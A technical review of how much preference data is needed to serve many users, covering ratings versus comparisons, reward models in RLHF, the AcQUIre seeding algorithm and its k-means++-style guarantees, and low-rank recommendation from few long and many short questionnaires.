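# How little preference data is enough to serve many users well

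## The problem of serving many people after asking few questions

Preference elicitation means asking people what they want rather than watching what they click or buy. Decision analysts and market researchers have long used it, and designers of recommender systems and language models now depend on it too. Researchers call the answers preference data, which can be ratings, choices, comparisons or plain statements. A query is one question put to one person.

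A provider that adapts to its users would do best if it knew every user's preferences completely, but no provider does. Answering questions takes effort, and most users will answer only a few. The provider knows nothing about a new user, a situation researchers call cold start. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, point out that cold start also occurs with existing users whenever a new task depends on preferences their history doesn't reveal. For example, someone who has shown how they like code comments written may never have shown how they like to receive medical advice.

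The provider may be able to ask few questions if preferences have shared structure, meaning regularities across people that let some answers predict others. For example, users who want detailed explanations often also value worked examples, so one answer is evidence about both preferences. Users may fall into a few types, or their preferences may vary along a few underlying dimensions (a table of users and items with that property is called low-rank). Without either kind of structure, the provider would have to ask everyone about everything.

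### Utility, ratings and comparisons

Utility measures how good an option is for a given user, and loss measures how bad it is. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (Vendrov, Lu and colleagues, 2020) gives a typical set-up for a recommender. Each item is a list of attribute values, each user is a list of weights for those attributes, and the user's utility for an item is the sum of weight times value over all the attributes. Regret is the utility of the user's best item minus the utility of the item they got.

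Adding up users' utilities also assumes that a utility of 0.6 means the same for one person as for another. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) keep every user's utilities between 0 and 1. This stops any one user from dominating the average, but it doesn't show whether different users' scales match.

Users can't report such numbers directly, so the provider has to ask something easier. It can ask for a rating, which places one item on a scale, or a pairwise comparison, in which the user says which of two items they prefer. A rating appears to carry more information, since a score from 0 to 100 can take about a hundred values while a comparison yields a single bit, and two ratings are enough to work out the comparison.

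Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested that reasoning on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. They ran seven tasks with 100 subjects each, randomly assigning each subject to type in numbers or to pick the larger of two. For distances between cities, 17% of the direct comparisons were wrong, against 46% of the orderings derived from typed numbers. Comparisons did better in all seven tasks, but by much less on the two closest to taste. Those two have no right answer, so the researchers measured disagreement, which was 29% for comparisons and 31% for ratings of product taglines, and 22% and 27% for the relevance of search results. Comparisons were also faster (251 seconds against 342 for the taglines), partly because each pair needs only one comparison but two ratings.

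Even after careful training, the rating scale can also vary substantially between people, and within one person on different days, according to *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017). Recommender researchers call the resulting limit the magic barrier. *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (2017) explains that if users re-rate the same items inconsistently, improvement below a certain error score is pointless.

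Researchers disagree about whether comparisons are easier than ratings. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) describes ratings as quick, often a single click, and comparisons as demanding, because the user must keep two texts or videos in mind. This view probably differs from that of Shah and colleagues because the tasks differ. Giving a thumbs-up takes less effort than choosing a number from 0 to 100, and comparing two essays takes longer than comparing two circles.

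Since people don't always choose the option they like better, analysts need some allowance for noise. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in utility into a probability of choice:

$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(u(a)-u(b))}}$$

Here $u(a)$ and $u(b)$ are the user's utilities for the two options, and $\beta$ sets how sharply choices follow utility. With $\beta = 1$, an option whose utility is higher by 1 wins about 73% of the time. Analysts mostly use the formula in reverse, inferring a difference of about 1 if $a$ wins 73 times in 100. The formula depends only on the difference between the utilities, so analysts can't tell from comparisons whether the user likes both options or neither.

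The weak step is working backward from people's choices to how much they value each answer. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, consider two improvements to an answer, removing an obvious spelling mistake and removing dangerous medical advice. Nearly everybody prefers the improved answer in both cases, so a model fitted to these choices gives the two improvements equal weight. They prove that no algorithm using only comparisons can always select the language model its developer would most prefer. They therefore asked annotators how much they would pay for the better response, which annotators reported took 6–10% longer per item. A reward fitted to these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one fitted to choices alone. The test favours the payment data because it measures how well each reward predicts payments, but it also shows that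 the amounts were more than noise.

### Measuring the distance from full information

The full-information benchmark is the result a provider would reach if it knew every user's preferences completely. It depends on what the provider may do with that knowledge. In *Initializing Services in Interactive ML Systems for Diverse Users* (Bose, Curmei and colleagues, 2023), the provider runs a fixed number of services and each user picks the one with the least loss, so the benchmark is the best possible set of that many services. For Gölz and colleagues, it is the single policy with the highest average utility. For a chatbot that tailors every answer, the benchmark is the best answer for each person, which is more demanding than either.

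Theorists usually state the distance from the benchmark as an approximation ratio, a guaranteed limit on how many times worse than the benchmark a result can be. In the multi-service case, the expected total loss is within a factor of the optimum that grows with the logarithm of the number of services. Such a guarantee holds for every population that meets the assumptions, including difficult ones that nobody has observed.

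Experimenters more often report the share of the gap closed between a generic and a fully informed result:

$$\text{share of the gap closed} = \frac{m - g}{f - g}$$

Here $g$ is the score of a response written without knowing anything about the user, $f$ is the score of one written from the user's complete profile, and $m$ is the score of the method under test. The formula comes from the cold-start experiments of Bose and colleagues, which used simulated users (programs that answer in place of people). A provider that asked nothing and assumed the population's average preferences already closed 72% to 82% of the gap between $g$ and $f$, so a high share doesn't prove that the questions helped. Shares from different experiments are also hard to compare. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) reports that the best general-purpose scoring model captured no more than 23% of the "oracle headroom"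 in choosing among candidate texts, but the task, the score and the candidates were all different.

A third measure is held-out accuracy, the fraction of comparisons kept out of training in which a model scores the preferred option higher. Random guessing gets 50%.

The same recommendation can look good or bad depending on which measure the provider reports. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 100, and a user's best film is worth 90 to her, the generic recommendation 80 and the system's choice 85. The ratio of the best film's utility to that of the system's choice is 90/85, or about 1.06. If the provider measures loss instead, as the distance from 100, the best film has a loss of 10 and the system's choice a loss of 15, a ratio of 1.5. The system closes 50% of the gap between the generic recommendation and the best film, but scores zero on a test of whether it found her favourite.

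Goldberger and Rudi (2026) face the same choice of measure in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, which studies how to pick the best few of many candidates. They prefer the expected shortfall in utility to the probability of picking exactly the right set, because that probability counts every miss equally, while a serious mistake can lose far more utility than a marginal one. High held-out accuracy also doesn't guarantee good choices, because a model may order thousands of pairs of mediocre options correctly and still go wrong among the top few, which are the ones the provider has to choose between. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) discusses this discrepancy under the name "proxy gap".

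### Three budgets

A provider's budget limits how many users it asks and how many queries each of them gets. Within that budget, the provider also chooses which queries to ask, and that choice determines how useful the answers are.

Methods presented as needing little preference data often need little in only one of these respects. The multi-service method of Bose and colleagues learns the full preferences of just one user per service, but it also observes how well the existing services suit everybody else. The cold-start method asks each new user only five questions, but it first learns from the complete profiles of earlier users.

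Nor can a provider always make up for few queries per user by asking more users. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user supplies a single comparison, no method can guarantee the best average utility, however many users take part. For some populations the ratio of achievable to achieved utility is at least

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

which for $\beta = 5$ comes to about 2.5. In such a population the users get some 40% of the average utility they could have had. Another ten million users with one comparison each would leave the bound where it is.

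The main gain in choosing queries comes from basing each one on earlier answers. Goldberger and Rudi suggest asking for thumbs-up ratings early on, to get a rough picture of which items are good, and for comparisons among the contenders later. Starting with comparisons would waste many of them on pairs of bad items. In simulations with a fixed budget, Fageot and colleagues likewise found that a mixture of the two beat either kind alone, provided that the order of the top items mattered most and the comparisons concentrated on those items. A query's expected value of information is how much it should improve the decision if the provider had to decide straight afterwards. Judging queries only by this measure can undervalue them, because a query whose answer cannot change the current selection gets a value of zero, even when it would show the provider where to ask next.

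### An example with four types of user

If 1,000 users each like or dislike each of 100 items, the full table has 100,000 ratings. Now suppose that every user is one of four equally common types, and that users of the same type agree about everything.

The provider picks users at random and gives each a full questionnaire until it has found all four types. The first user is always a new type. After that, three in four users belong to a type not yet found, so finding the second type takes 4/3 questionnaires on average. The third takes another 2 on average, and the last another 4. The total averages about 8.3 questionnaires, or 833 ratings.

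For each of the remaining 992 or so users, the provider only needs to find the user's type. Two yes/no questions can distinguish the four types if the first is about an item that two types like and two dislike, and the second is about an item that one type in each of those pairs likes and the other dislikes. This adds about 1,980 answers, bringing the total to about 2,800. The provider now knows every rating exactly after collecting under 3% of the table.

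The saving depends on all of those assumptions. The provider has to know that there are four types, or it can't tell when to stop. It also matters that the types are equally common, because if one type accounts for only 10 of the 1,000 users, random picking takes about 91 questionnaires on average to reach it.

If each answer is independently wrong one time in ten, both placing questions come out right for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of users, and the provider assigns nearly 190 people the wrong taste. Asking three questions for each split and taking the majority answer places about 94% of users correctly, but triples the placing queries to nearly 6,000. The full questionnaires also need redundancy, since each now contains around ten wrong answers.

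Real deviation from type is harder to deal with than inconsistency, because repeating the question doesn't help. Suppose every user departs from their type on 20 of the 100 items, with a different random 20 for each user. Even a provider that knows each type's profile perfectly and has placed every user in the right type predicts only 80% of the ratings correctly. Copying one questioned user's answers to the rest of the type does worse, because two users of the same type agree on only 68% of items (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The provider can find the 20,000 exceptions only by asking each user directly, and it doesn't know beforehand which items to ask about.

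How much this hurts again depends on the measure. An exception about a film the provider would never recommend does not reduce the user's utility, but it counts in full against accuracy.

### Language models trained on human preferences

Developers of language models face the same problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, and the developer fits a reward model to the comparisons, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula. The reward model scores a response by how much people will probably like it, and the developer then trains the language model to produce responses that score well. Developers normally use a pooled model, which is a single reward model trained on everybody's preference data with no adjustment for the individual. Gölz and colleagues describe the result as the utility of a "mythical user".

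A reward model trained on pooled comparisons can be wrong even about which response is better on average. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A by 2 units of utility, and 40% prefer response B by 4. B is better on average, by 0.4 units. Under Bradley–Terry with $\beta = 1$, the majority pick A 88% of the time and the minority pick B 98% of the time, so A wins about 54% of all comparisons and the pooled model will score it higher.

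The usual alternative uses the same features of responses for everyone and gives each user their own weights on them. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) proves that learning such a model at the best possible rate requires users diverse enough that their weights together cover every direction in the features that could change which response is best. For example, if nobody in the data cares about tone, the model can't learn what tone is from their choices. A small sample of similar people may therefore not be enough, however many questions each of them answers.

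It is still unclear whether personalisation is worthwhile in practice. Kang cites studies in which personalised methods beat pooled ones, and another in which pooled baselines often did as well or better. Ma and colleagues built pairs of responses that were both of good general quality, but only one met a particular user's criteria while the other avoided them. The best model they tested in early 2026, Gemini-3-Flash, picked the right response in 75.94% of pairs in its best subject area. It had also written the responses, and it judged them without any information about the user, so the figure mostly measures how well general taste predicts a user's preferences. Reward models fine-tuned for personalisation, all much smaller, reached 67.6% at most.

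## Designing several services after questioning one user for each

A provider can run several services and let people pick among them, instead of using one pooled model or building a separate model for every user. Netflix's homepage works roughly like this. Different recommendation models produce different rows of films, and viewers choose the row that appeals to them. Bose and colleagues use this example in their paper on launching several services at once, and put the number of models at 1,300.

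Their provider has $n$ users and can afford $k$ services, with $k$ much smaller than $n$. Each user $i$ has an ideal service $\phi_i$, and $L_i(\theta)$ is the user's loss on a service $\theta$. Since everyone takes the service that suits them best, the provider wants the $k$ services that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{j \le k}\ L_i(\theta_j).$$

Finding this full-information benchmark is NP-hard even with complete preference data, which means no known fast method solves every case.

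The starting services matter because services usually retrain on their own users, and that process can stall far from the benchmark. Suppose six users want the values 0, 1, 10, 11, 20 and 21, loss is the distance between user and service, and the provider starts its three services at 0, 1 and 10. The users at 10, 11, 20 and 21 all choose the third service, which retrains to their midpoint, 15.5. No user then gains by switching, so the services stop changing. The total loss is 20, whereas one service per pair of neighboring users would have given 3.

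### Picking users in proportion to their loss

Bose and colleagues call their algorithm AcQUIre, short for "Adaptively Querying Users for Initialization". It has four steps:

1. Pick a user at random, learn their full preferences and launch a service that suits them exactly.
2. Let everybody choose among the services launched so far, and record each user's loss on the one they take.
3. Pick the next user with probability proportional to that loss, learn their full preferences and launch a service for them.
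4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are $k$ services.

AcQUIre assumes that the provider can learn a selected user's preferences, and later work with the same first author covers which questions to ask.

For the earlier population of 1,000 users who belong to four exact types, the method needs exactly four full questionnaires, while random picking needed about 8.3. Once the provider has served one member of a type, the others of that type have no loss, so the provider never picks them. The method still needs only four questionnaires if one type has just 10 members, while random picking needed about 91.

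When tastes are less tidy, the provider can make mistakes. For example, with four users at 0, 1, 10 and 11, two services, and distance as the loss, the lowest possible total loss is 2. If the provider starts with the user at 0, the others have losses of 1, 10 and 11, so it picks the user at 1 with probability 1/22. Both services are then at the same end, and the total loss is 19. Either of the other picks gives 2, so the average is 2 + 17/22, or about 2.77. Starting with the user at 1 gives an average of 2.85, and the other two starting points are symmetric, so AcQUIre averages about 2.8. A provider that picked its second user uniformly from the other three would choose the neighbour one time in three and average about 7.7.

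The rule for picking users comes from k-means++, an algorithm that Arthur and Vassilvitskii (2007) designed to sort known data points into clusters. It picks each new cluster centre from the data points, choosing a point with probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest existing centre. The algorithm has every point's position available, but uses only those distances to make the pick. Bose and colleagues noticed that a user's loss can replace the distance, and that a provider can observe a loss without knowing the preferences behind it.

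### The guarantee and its assumptions

Bose and colleagues prove that the total loss right after the last launch, averaged over the random picks, is at most

$$K_{\text{OPT}}\,(2+\ln k)$$

times the full-information benchmark. Going from 10 services to 100 raises the second factor only from 4.3 to 6.6. $K_{\text{OPT}}$ depends on how alike the users are.

The theorem needs two assumptions. Every user must have exactly one ideal service, on which their loss is zero. Also, for any two users $i$ and $j$ there must be a constant $c_{ij}$ above zero such that, for every service $\theta$,

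$$c_{ij}\,L_i(\theta) \le L_j(\theta) + L_j(\phi_i) \quad\text{and}\quad c_{ij}\,L_i(\phi_j) \le L_i(\theta) + L_j(\theta).$$

The first inequality means that if $j$ is content with both $\theta$ and $i$'s ideal service, then $i$ can't be very unhappy with $\theta$. The second means that if some service suits both users, then the service built for $j$ will suit $i$ reasonably well. AcQUIre relies on this shared structure, so one user's satisfaction has to be evidence about another's, but users don't have to fall into types.

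The constant is 1 if the loss is a distance, 1/2 if it is a squared distance, and 1/3 if it is the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones. It can be even lower if users are bothered by different mistakes. For example, two people may both love action films while only one hates getting a documentary.

$K_{\text{OPT}}$ combines these constants within each group $B$ of users who would share a service in the optimal set:

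$$K_{\text{OPT}} = \max_{B}\ 4\cdot\frac{\max_{j\in B}\ \text{average}_{i \in B}\,(1/c_{ij})}{\min_{j\in B}\ \text{average}_{i \in B}\,(c_{ij})}.$$

If all the constants equal $c$, this reduces to $4/c^2$, which is 4 for distance, 16 for squared distance and 36 for the Huber loss. Users in different groups can differ by any amount.

Bose and colleagues note that a few badly matched pairs do little harm in a large group, because the formula averages over the group. One user who matches nobody does much more harm. Suppose 99 members of a group of 100 weigh prediction errors identically, and the last weighs one kind of error five times as heavily. With squared error, $c$ falls from 1/2 to 1/10 for every pair that includes the last user, and $K_{\text{OPT}}$ rises from 16 to more than 350. The provider also can't calculate $K_{\text{OPT}}$ in advance, because it would need everybody's preferences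 to know the groups.

Even with a small constant, the bound can be too loose to be informative. In the four-user example it comes to 4 × (2 + ln 2), or about 10.8 times the optimum. This allows a total loss of 21.5, but the worst pair of users the provider could pick gives only 19. The theorem is more useful for large populations, where a bad start could otherwise lead to a loss thousands of times the optimum.

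### Where the two factors come from

The proof analyses the optimal groups, which the provider never sees. If the provider questioned a random member of a group, that person's ideal service would suit the rest of the group fairly well, by the second inequality. But AcQUIre favours people with high losses, so the provider may have questioned an unusual member. The first inequality limits how much worse this makes the result, and the two steps together give $K_{\text{OPT}}$.

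This limit doesn't apply to a group from which the provider has picked nobody. But the provider is more likely to pick someone from a group with a larger loss, so it will probably miss only groups that add little to the total, and these misses produce the logarithm.

An example from Reddy (2026), in *The Exact Approximation Ratio of k-means++*, makes the arithmetic visible for squared distance. One large group has an optimal loss of 1, or about 2 if its service suits a random member exactly. There are also $k-1$ isolated users, each with a huge loss $q$ until they get a service of their own. While $j$ of them are still waiting, the next pick falls back into the large group with probability of about $2/(jq)$. That wasted pick costs $q$, because one isolated user ends up without a service. The expected cost at this stage is therefore $2/j$. Adding up the stages gives

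$$2\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac{1}{k-1}\right),$$

which grows like $2\ln k$.

### The constant for squared distance

Bose and colleagues present their theorem as a generalisation of the k-means++ guarantee. Arthur and Vassilvitskii proved a ratio of $8(2+\ln k)$ for squared distance. The new theorem has the same form, but its constant $K_{\text{OPT}}$ is 16 in that case instead of 8.

The difference arises when a group's service is designed for a random member. Under squared distance, the best service for a group is the average of its members' preferences, and Arthur and Vassilvitskii use this to show that designing for a random member gives, on average, exactly twice the group's minimum loss. The inequalities of Bose and colleagues cover many other kinds of loss, for which the average may not be the best service, and they guarantee only at most four times the minimum. Arthur and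 Vassilvitskii's guarantee weakens by the same factor of two when they extend their theorem to general distances.

For squared distance, the two procedures pick in the same way, so any guarantee for k-means++ also holds for AcQUIre. *Improved Guarantees for k-means++ and k-means++ Parallel* (Makarychev, Reddy and Shan, 2020) lowered the 8 in that guarantee to 5. In November 2026, Reddy found the exact worst-case ratio for every number of services $k$ and verified the proof in Lean, a computer proof checker. The ratio is the sum above plus 2 for 19 or more services, and somewhat higher than that formula for 2 to 18.

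| Services | Bose and colleagues | Arthur and Vassilvitskii | Makarychev and colleagues | Reddy (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43.1 | 21.5 | 13.5 | 5 |
| 10 | 68.8 | 34.4 | 21.5 | 7.9 |
| 100 | 105.7 | 52.8 | 33.0 | 12.4 |

The exact ratios also show that the version with the factor 5 is not tight, although Bose and colleagues describe it as tight in their appendix. The ratios apply only if every user weighs errors in the same way, so a provider whose users weigh them differently still has to rely on $K_{\text{OPT}}$.

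A provider with complete data could get a stronger guarantee in reasonable computing time. Reddy cites a recent method whose ratio for squared distance is barely above 4, regardless of the number of clusters. With 100 services, the guarantee weakens from about 4 to about 12 if the provider learns the full preferences of only 100 users.

### Why greedy choice falls behind

In the four-user example, the provider would do better to question the user with the largest loss. This greedy rule always picks someone from the other pair, which gives the optimal total loss of 2. When the loss is a distance, the rule also protects the worst-off user, keeping the largest individual loss within twice the lowest possible.

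The greedy rule can do badly on total loss, though. Suppose 100 users are at 0, 100 are at 10, and two isolated users are at 100 and 200. The provider can run three services and places the first at 0. The greedy rule places the next at 200 and the last at 100, which leaves the hundred users at 10 with a combined loss of 1,000. The optimum is 90. AcQUIre averages about 110, because it is much more likely to select one of the hundred mildly dissatisfied users than one of the two very dissatisfied ones. Picking all three users uniformly at random averages about 530, which also beats the greedy rule.

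Bose and colleagues found the same pattern with commute times from 2021 US census data. They imagined a transport authority that wants to offer podcasts that match the length of people's commutes. Each service was a linear formula that predicted commute time from characteristics such as age, income, education and means of transport. Each user was one of 7,025 areas, so questioning one user meant collecting data from many residents of an area and fitting a formula to it.

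The researchers compared AcQUIre with random choice, greedy choice and a version of greedy choice that adds random noise to the losses before taking the largest (epsilon-greedy). They averaged each method's results over 500 runs. AcQUIre and its fairness variant did best. Both greedy methods did well with fewer than ten services, but as the number grew, even random choice did better than they did. This is probably because the worst-off area early on represents a large group without a suitable service, but later it is just an unusual area, so a service designed for it helps few others.

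The second test used 10 million film ratings by 71,567 viewers from the public MovieLens collection. The researchers set aside the top 200 films and divided the viewers into 1,000 subpopulations by their ratings of the other films. They built services from half of the viewers in each subpopulation and tested them on the other half. Loss was the extra error in predicting ratings, compared with a model fitted to that subpopulation. AcQUIre again did best. Greedy choice worked only when there were few services, but in this test the added noise largely fixed this.

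The film test was easier than a real launch. The researchers formed the subpopulations from millions of ratings of other films, which a provider starting from nothing would not have. Questioning one "user" also meant using the ratings of about 36 viewers on average. Neither test measured how far the services were from the best possible set, so the tests show that AcQUIre picks users better than the alternatives but not how close its results come to those possible with full information.

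After launch, the researchers let the services retrain on their own users until nothing changed. The services that began with AcQUIre settled faster and at a lower total loss than the others. When the researchers replaced the linear formulas with small neural networks, which violate the theorem's assumptions, AcQUIre performed almost as well as before.

Bose and colleagues also report that AcQUIre took 300 seconds with a billion users, while the greedy methods took over 100,000 seconds with 10 million. This gap probably comes from how they programmed the methods, since finding the largest loss takes one pass through the list of users, much like drawing a user in proportion to loss.

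### Protecting the worst-off group

The total loss can be low even when every service suits a small group badly. Bose and colleagues therefore offer a variant, Fair AcQUIre, for providers that want to minimise the average loss of the worst-off among $m$ demographic groups. The provider divides each user's chance of selection by the size of their group. The first user is then equally likely to come from any group, and later picks depend on each group's average loss instead of its total loss.

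The guarantee becomes $m\,K_{\text{fair}}\,(2+\ln k)$, where $K_{\text{fair}}$ is the counterpart of $K_{\text{OPT}}$ with users weighted by group size. The factor of $m$ arises because the proof bounds the sum of the groups' average losses, which can be up to $m$ times the average loss of the worst-off group. Ordinary AcQUIre has a weaker guarantee for this goal. If all the $c_{ij}$ are equal, its bound is larger by a factor of the largest group's size divided by the smallest's, which is about ten for the racial groups in the census data.

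In the census test, the variant lowered the average loss of every demographic group compared with random choice weighted by group size, so helping the worst-off group didn't hurt the others. The worst-off group's loss was at least 15% lower over a wide range of $k$ when the researchers grouped people by sex, and 7% to 26% lower when they grouped them by race. The provider must know everyone's group before it starts using the variant, which may mean asking every user another question.

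### What the provider still has to observe

The provider needs every user's loss after each launch except the last. With ten services and the 7,025 census areas, it needs 63,225 observed losses in addition to the full data from ten areas. The provider can't collect these losses in advance, because it can't see how well a service suits people until they use it. Methods that sample rows and columns of a preference table don't need these launches.

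Bose and colleagues suggest ratings or hours spent online as signs of loss. One observation per user is enough in each round if people choose the best service available, but they may not know which is best without trying several. Differences between users' scales also affect the selection, since someone who reports twice the loss for the same annoyance is twice as likely to get a service of their own.

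The theorem covers only the loss after the final launch. In the four-user example, the total loss during the first round is 20 or 22, at least ten times the optimum, and real users may not wait for something better. Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, point out that people may switch services or use one only for the tasks it already does well, which affects what a provider can learn about them. This is a particular problem for AcQUIre because the users it is most likely to select also have the most reason to leave.

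A bad result is also hard to undo, because each new attempt would require the provider to run $k$ more questionnaires and $k$ more launches. Somebody clustering a data file can simply run k-means++ twenty times and keep the best result. In the four-user example, about one attempt in 21 ends with a loss of 19 instead of 2.

For linear predictors, Bose and colleagues account for the sampling error that arises when the provider sees only some members of each subpopulation. Nearly the same guarantee holds if the samples are large enough, but the required size grows with the square root of the number of subpopulations and the inverse square of the permitted error. For 7,025 areas and an error of 10%, these two terms multiply to about 8,400 people per area, before the formula's other factors. The result also assumes that the answers contain no noise, and Bose and colleagues leave noisy observations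 and outliers to future work.

Research on k-means++ suggests which kinds of noise would matter. *Noisy k-means++ is Not too Noisy* (Shah, 2026) proves that if every selection probability is within a small percentage of its correct value, the guarantee worsens by only a similar proportion. But if only the total error across users is small, a small amount of probability can move to the wrong users, and no finite guarantee is possible even with two services.

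To see why, suppose that 999 users want the same thing and one wants something else. After the provider has served one of the 999, only the user with different preferences has any loss, so AcQUIre selects that user with certainty. If measurement errors give the satisfied users even a combined 1% chance of being selected, the expected loss is above zero while the optimum is zero, so no multiple of the optimum can bound it. Data on hours spent online could easily contain such errors, since people sometimes log off early even when the service is ideal for them.

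Outliers cause a different problem. If a fifth user at 1,000 joins the four at 0, 1, 10 and 11, a provider that starts at 0 picks the fifth user next with probability 1,000/1,022, or about 98%. This is correct if the aim is to minimise total loss, because giving the fifth user one service and everybody else the other can reduce the total to 20, while using both services for the original four leaves it at 991 or more. But the original four then lose at least 20 between them, when they could have lost 2 with both services.

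*Improved Outlier Robust Seeding for k-means* (Deshpande, 2023) changes the sampling rule so that a guarantee holds for the ordinary points when outliers make up a fixed fraction of the data. In exchange, the method may use more than $k$ centres and discards slightly more points than necessary. Discarding the fifth user makes sense if the account is fake, but if it belongs to a real person with rare tastes, the provider would abandon the user its services suit worst. The provider can't tell from the observed losses which is the case.

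## Recommending products from a few long questionnaires and many short ones

AcQUIre can learn how well a service suits people only after launching it. A shop that wants preference data beforehand could ask a few customers about every product and everyone else about a short list. In *Competitive Recommendation Systems*, Drineas, Kerenidis and Raghavan (2002) worked out when those answers are enough to recommend most people something they like.

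### Tables with few underlying dimensions

They start from a table with a row for each of $m$ users and a column for each of $n$ products. Each cell holds one user's utility for one product. With 100,000 users and 10,000 products the table has a billion cells, but these may depend on far fewer numbers. Suppose only two attributes of a film affect how much people like it:

| | Film A | Film B | Film C | Film D |
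|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Humour | 0 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

A user who gives action a weight of 0.75 and humour a weight of 0.25 has utilities of 3, 1, 2 and 1.5 for the four films. If the provider knows each film's attributes, it can work out both weights from the user's ratings of A and B, and then predict the ratings of C and D.

Every user's row is a weighted sum of the same two rows, so the table has rank two however many users it covers. A table's rank is the smallest number of rows whose weighted sums can produce all the others. An $m \times n$ table of rank $r$ depends on only $r(m+n-r)$ numbers. For rank 10, that is about 1.1 million for the billion cells.

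The provider usually doesn't know which attributes matter. If it had the whole table, it could find the underlying dimensions with the singular value decomposition, which splits any table into layers:

$$A = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{T} + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^{T} + \dots$$

Each layer has a list $u$ with a score for every user, a list $v$ with a score for every product, and a strength $\sigma$. The layer adds $\sigma$ times the user's score times the product's score to each cell. Each list has length 1, meaning the squares of its scores add up to 1. The user lists from different layers are at right angles to each other, as are the product lists, so no layer repeats another. The layers run from strongest to weakest, and the number of layers with a strength above zero is the rank. Keeping the first $k$ layers gives the closest table of rank $k$, and the squared error is the sum of the squared strengths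 of the dropped layers.

Dropping even a weak layer can remove all information about some users' tastes. Suppose 1,000 users fall into types of 600, 300, 90 and 10 members, no two types like the same product, and each user's squared utilities add up to 1. Each type then forms one layer, whose squared strength equals the number of members. Dropping the weakest layer produces a squared error of only 1% of the sum of the table's squared entries, but it removes all information about the tastes of the ten users in the smallest type.

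### Measuring questions and recommendations separately

Drineas and colleagues assume that most users belong to one of $k$ types. They call an algorithm $c$-competitive for sampling if it uses answers from at most $ck$ rows and $ck$ columns. With fewer than $k$ rows, the provider would miss at least one type, so a $c$-competitive algorithm uses at most roughly $c$ times the minimum number of rows.

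The provider shows each user $r$ products, typically five to ten. The recommendation is good if at least one of them has a utility no more than $\delta$ below that of the user's $r$-th favourite. An algorithm is $f$-competitive for utility if, on average, at least a share $f$ of users get a good recommendation. A provider with the full table would achieve $f = 1$. The researchers admit that this definition is "somewhat weak", but argue that one appealing product is enough for a sale.

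This measure counts users, so it can differ from the share of achievable utility. At a score of 0.8, the other 20% of users may get nothing they want. The tolerance $\delta$ can also be looser than it looks, because the researchers scale each user's squared utilities to add up to 1. Someone who likes 150 products equally, and no others, has a utility of about 0.08 for each. If $\delta$ is 0.1, every product counts as good for that person.

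### Placing users with a short list

The provider proceeds as follows:

1. Pick some users at random and ask them to rate all $n$ products. Their answers reveal the profile of each main type.
2. Draw up a short list of products, favouring those with high utilities in the profiles, and ask everybody else to rate them.
3. Match each user's short answers to the closest profile, and recommend that type's favourites.

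To compare a user with a type, the provider multiplies their utilities for each product and adds up the results. Over all products, this sum is 1 if the user belongs to the type, and the researchers' result for this step assumes that it is at most 0.1 for any other type. The provider estimates the sum from the short list, and popular products contribute most to it.

The method needs about $k \log k\,(m+n)$ ratings, where $k$ is the number of user types and $m+n$ is the number of users and products combined. For 100,000 users, 10,000 products and ten types, that formula gives 2.5 million ratings, or 0.25% of all possible ratings, but it omits constants that greatly affect the total. To have a 99% chance of including every type, the provider needs about $\ln(100k)/q$ long questionnaires, where $q$ is the smallest type's share of the users. If every type has at least 5% of the users, 139 long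 questionnaires are enough. The proof allows types as small as 0.1% in this example, which would require about 6,900 long questionnaires.

For the short list, Drineas and colleagues use $10k/(9p)$ products, where $p$ is the acceptable chance of placing a user wrongly. With $p = 0.1$, each user rates 111 products. All the ratings together then fill 1.2% of the table if the smallest type has 5% of the users, and 7.9% if it has 0.1%. At ten seconds per rating, a short questionnaire takes about 18 minutes and a long one about 28 hours. They expect the shop to pay users to complete the long ones, as companies already do when they test new products.

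They also assume that users deviate very little from their type, and concede that even small departures from their assumptions cause a "substantial loss in competitiveness". Awerbuch, Patt-Shamir and colleagues (2005) object in *Improved recommendation systems* that the guarantee holds only if different types have essentially no favourite products in common and few users fall outside the main types. Their own simpler algorithms need neither condition, but still serve only users whose preferences many others share.

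### Good recommendations from a poor table

Drineas and colleagues also show how accurate a filled-in table has to be before its recommendations are good. Let $\varepsilon$ be the table's total squared error, as a share of the total squared utility. The share of users with a bad recommendation is then at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{r\delta^2}.$$

A user gets a bad recommendation only if $r$ products, each more than $\delta$ worse than the user's $r$-th favourite, have taken the places of the real favourites. The smallest squared error that can swap two products whose utilities differ by $\delta$ comes from lowering the better one by $\delta/2$ and raising the worse one by $\delta/2$. Swapping $r$ pairs changes $2r$ cells by $\delta/2$ each, which gives a squared error of $r\delta^2/2$ for that user. The squares in each row sum to 1, so those in the whole table sum to $m$, and the total squared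 error is at most $\varepsilon m$. At most $2\varepsilon m/(r\delta^2)$ users can therefore get bad recommendations.

The paper's example uses $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $r = 10$ and $\delta = 0.1$. The bound is then 0.02/0.1 = 0.2, so at least 80% of users get a good recommendation. Lowering $\delta$ to 0.05 reduces the guarantee to 20% of users. Raising $\varepsilon$ to 0.05 with the original $\delta$ removes the guarantee entirely.

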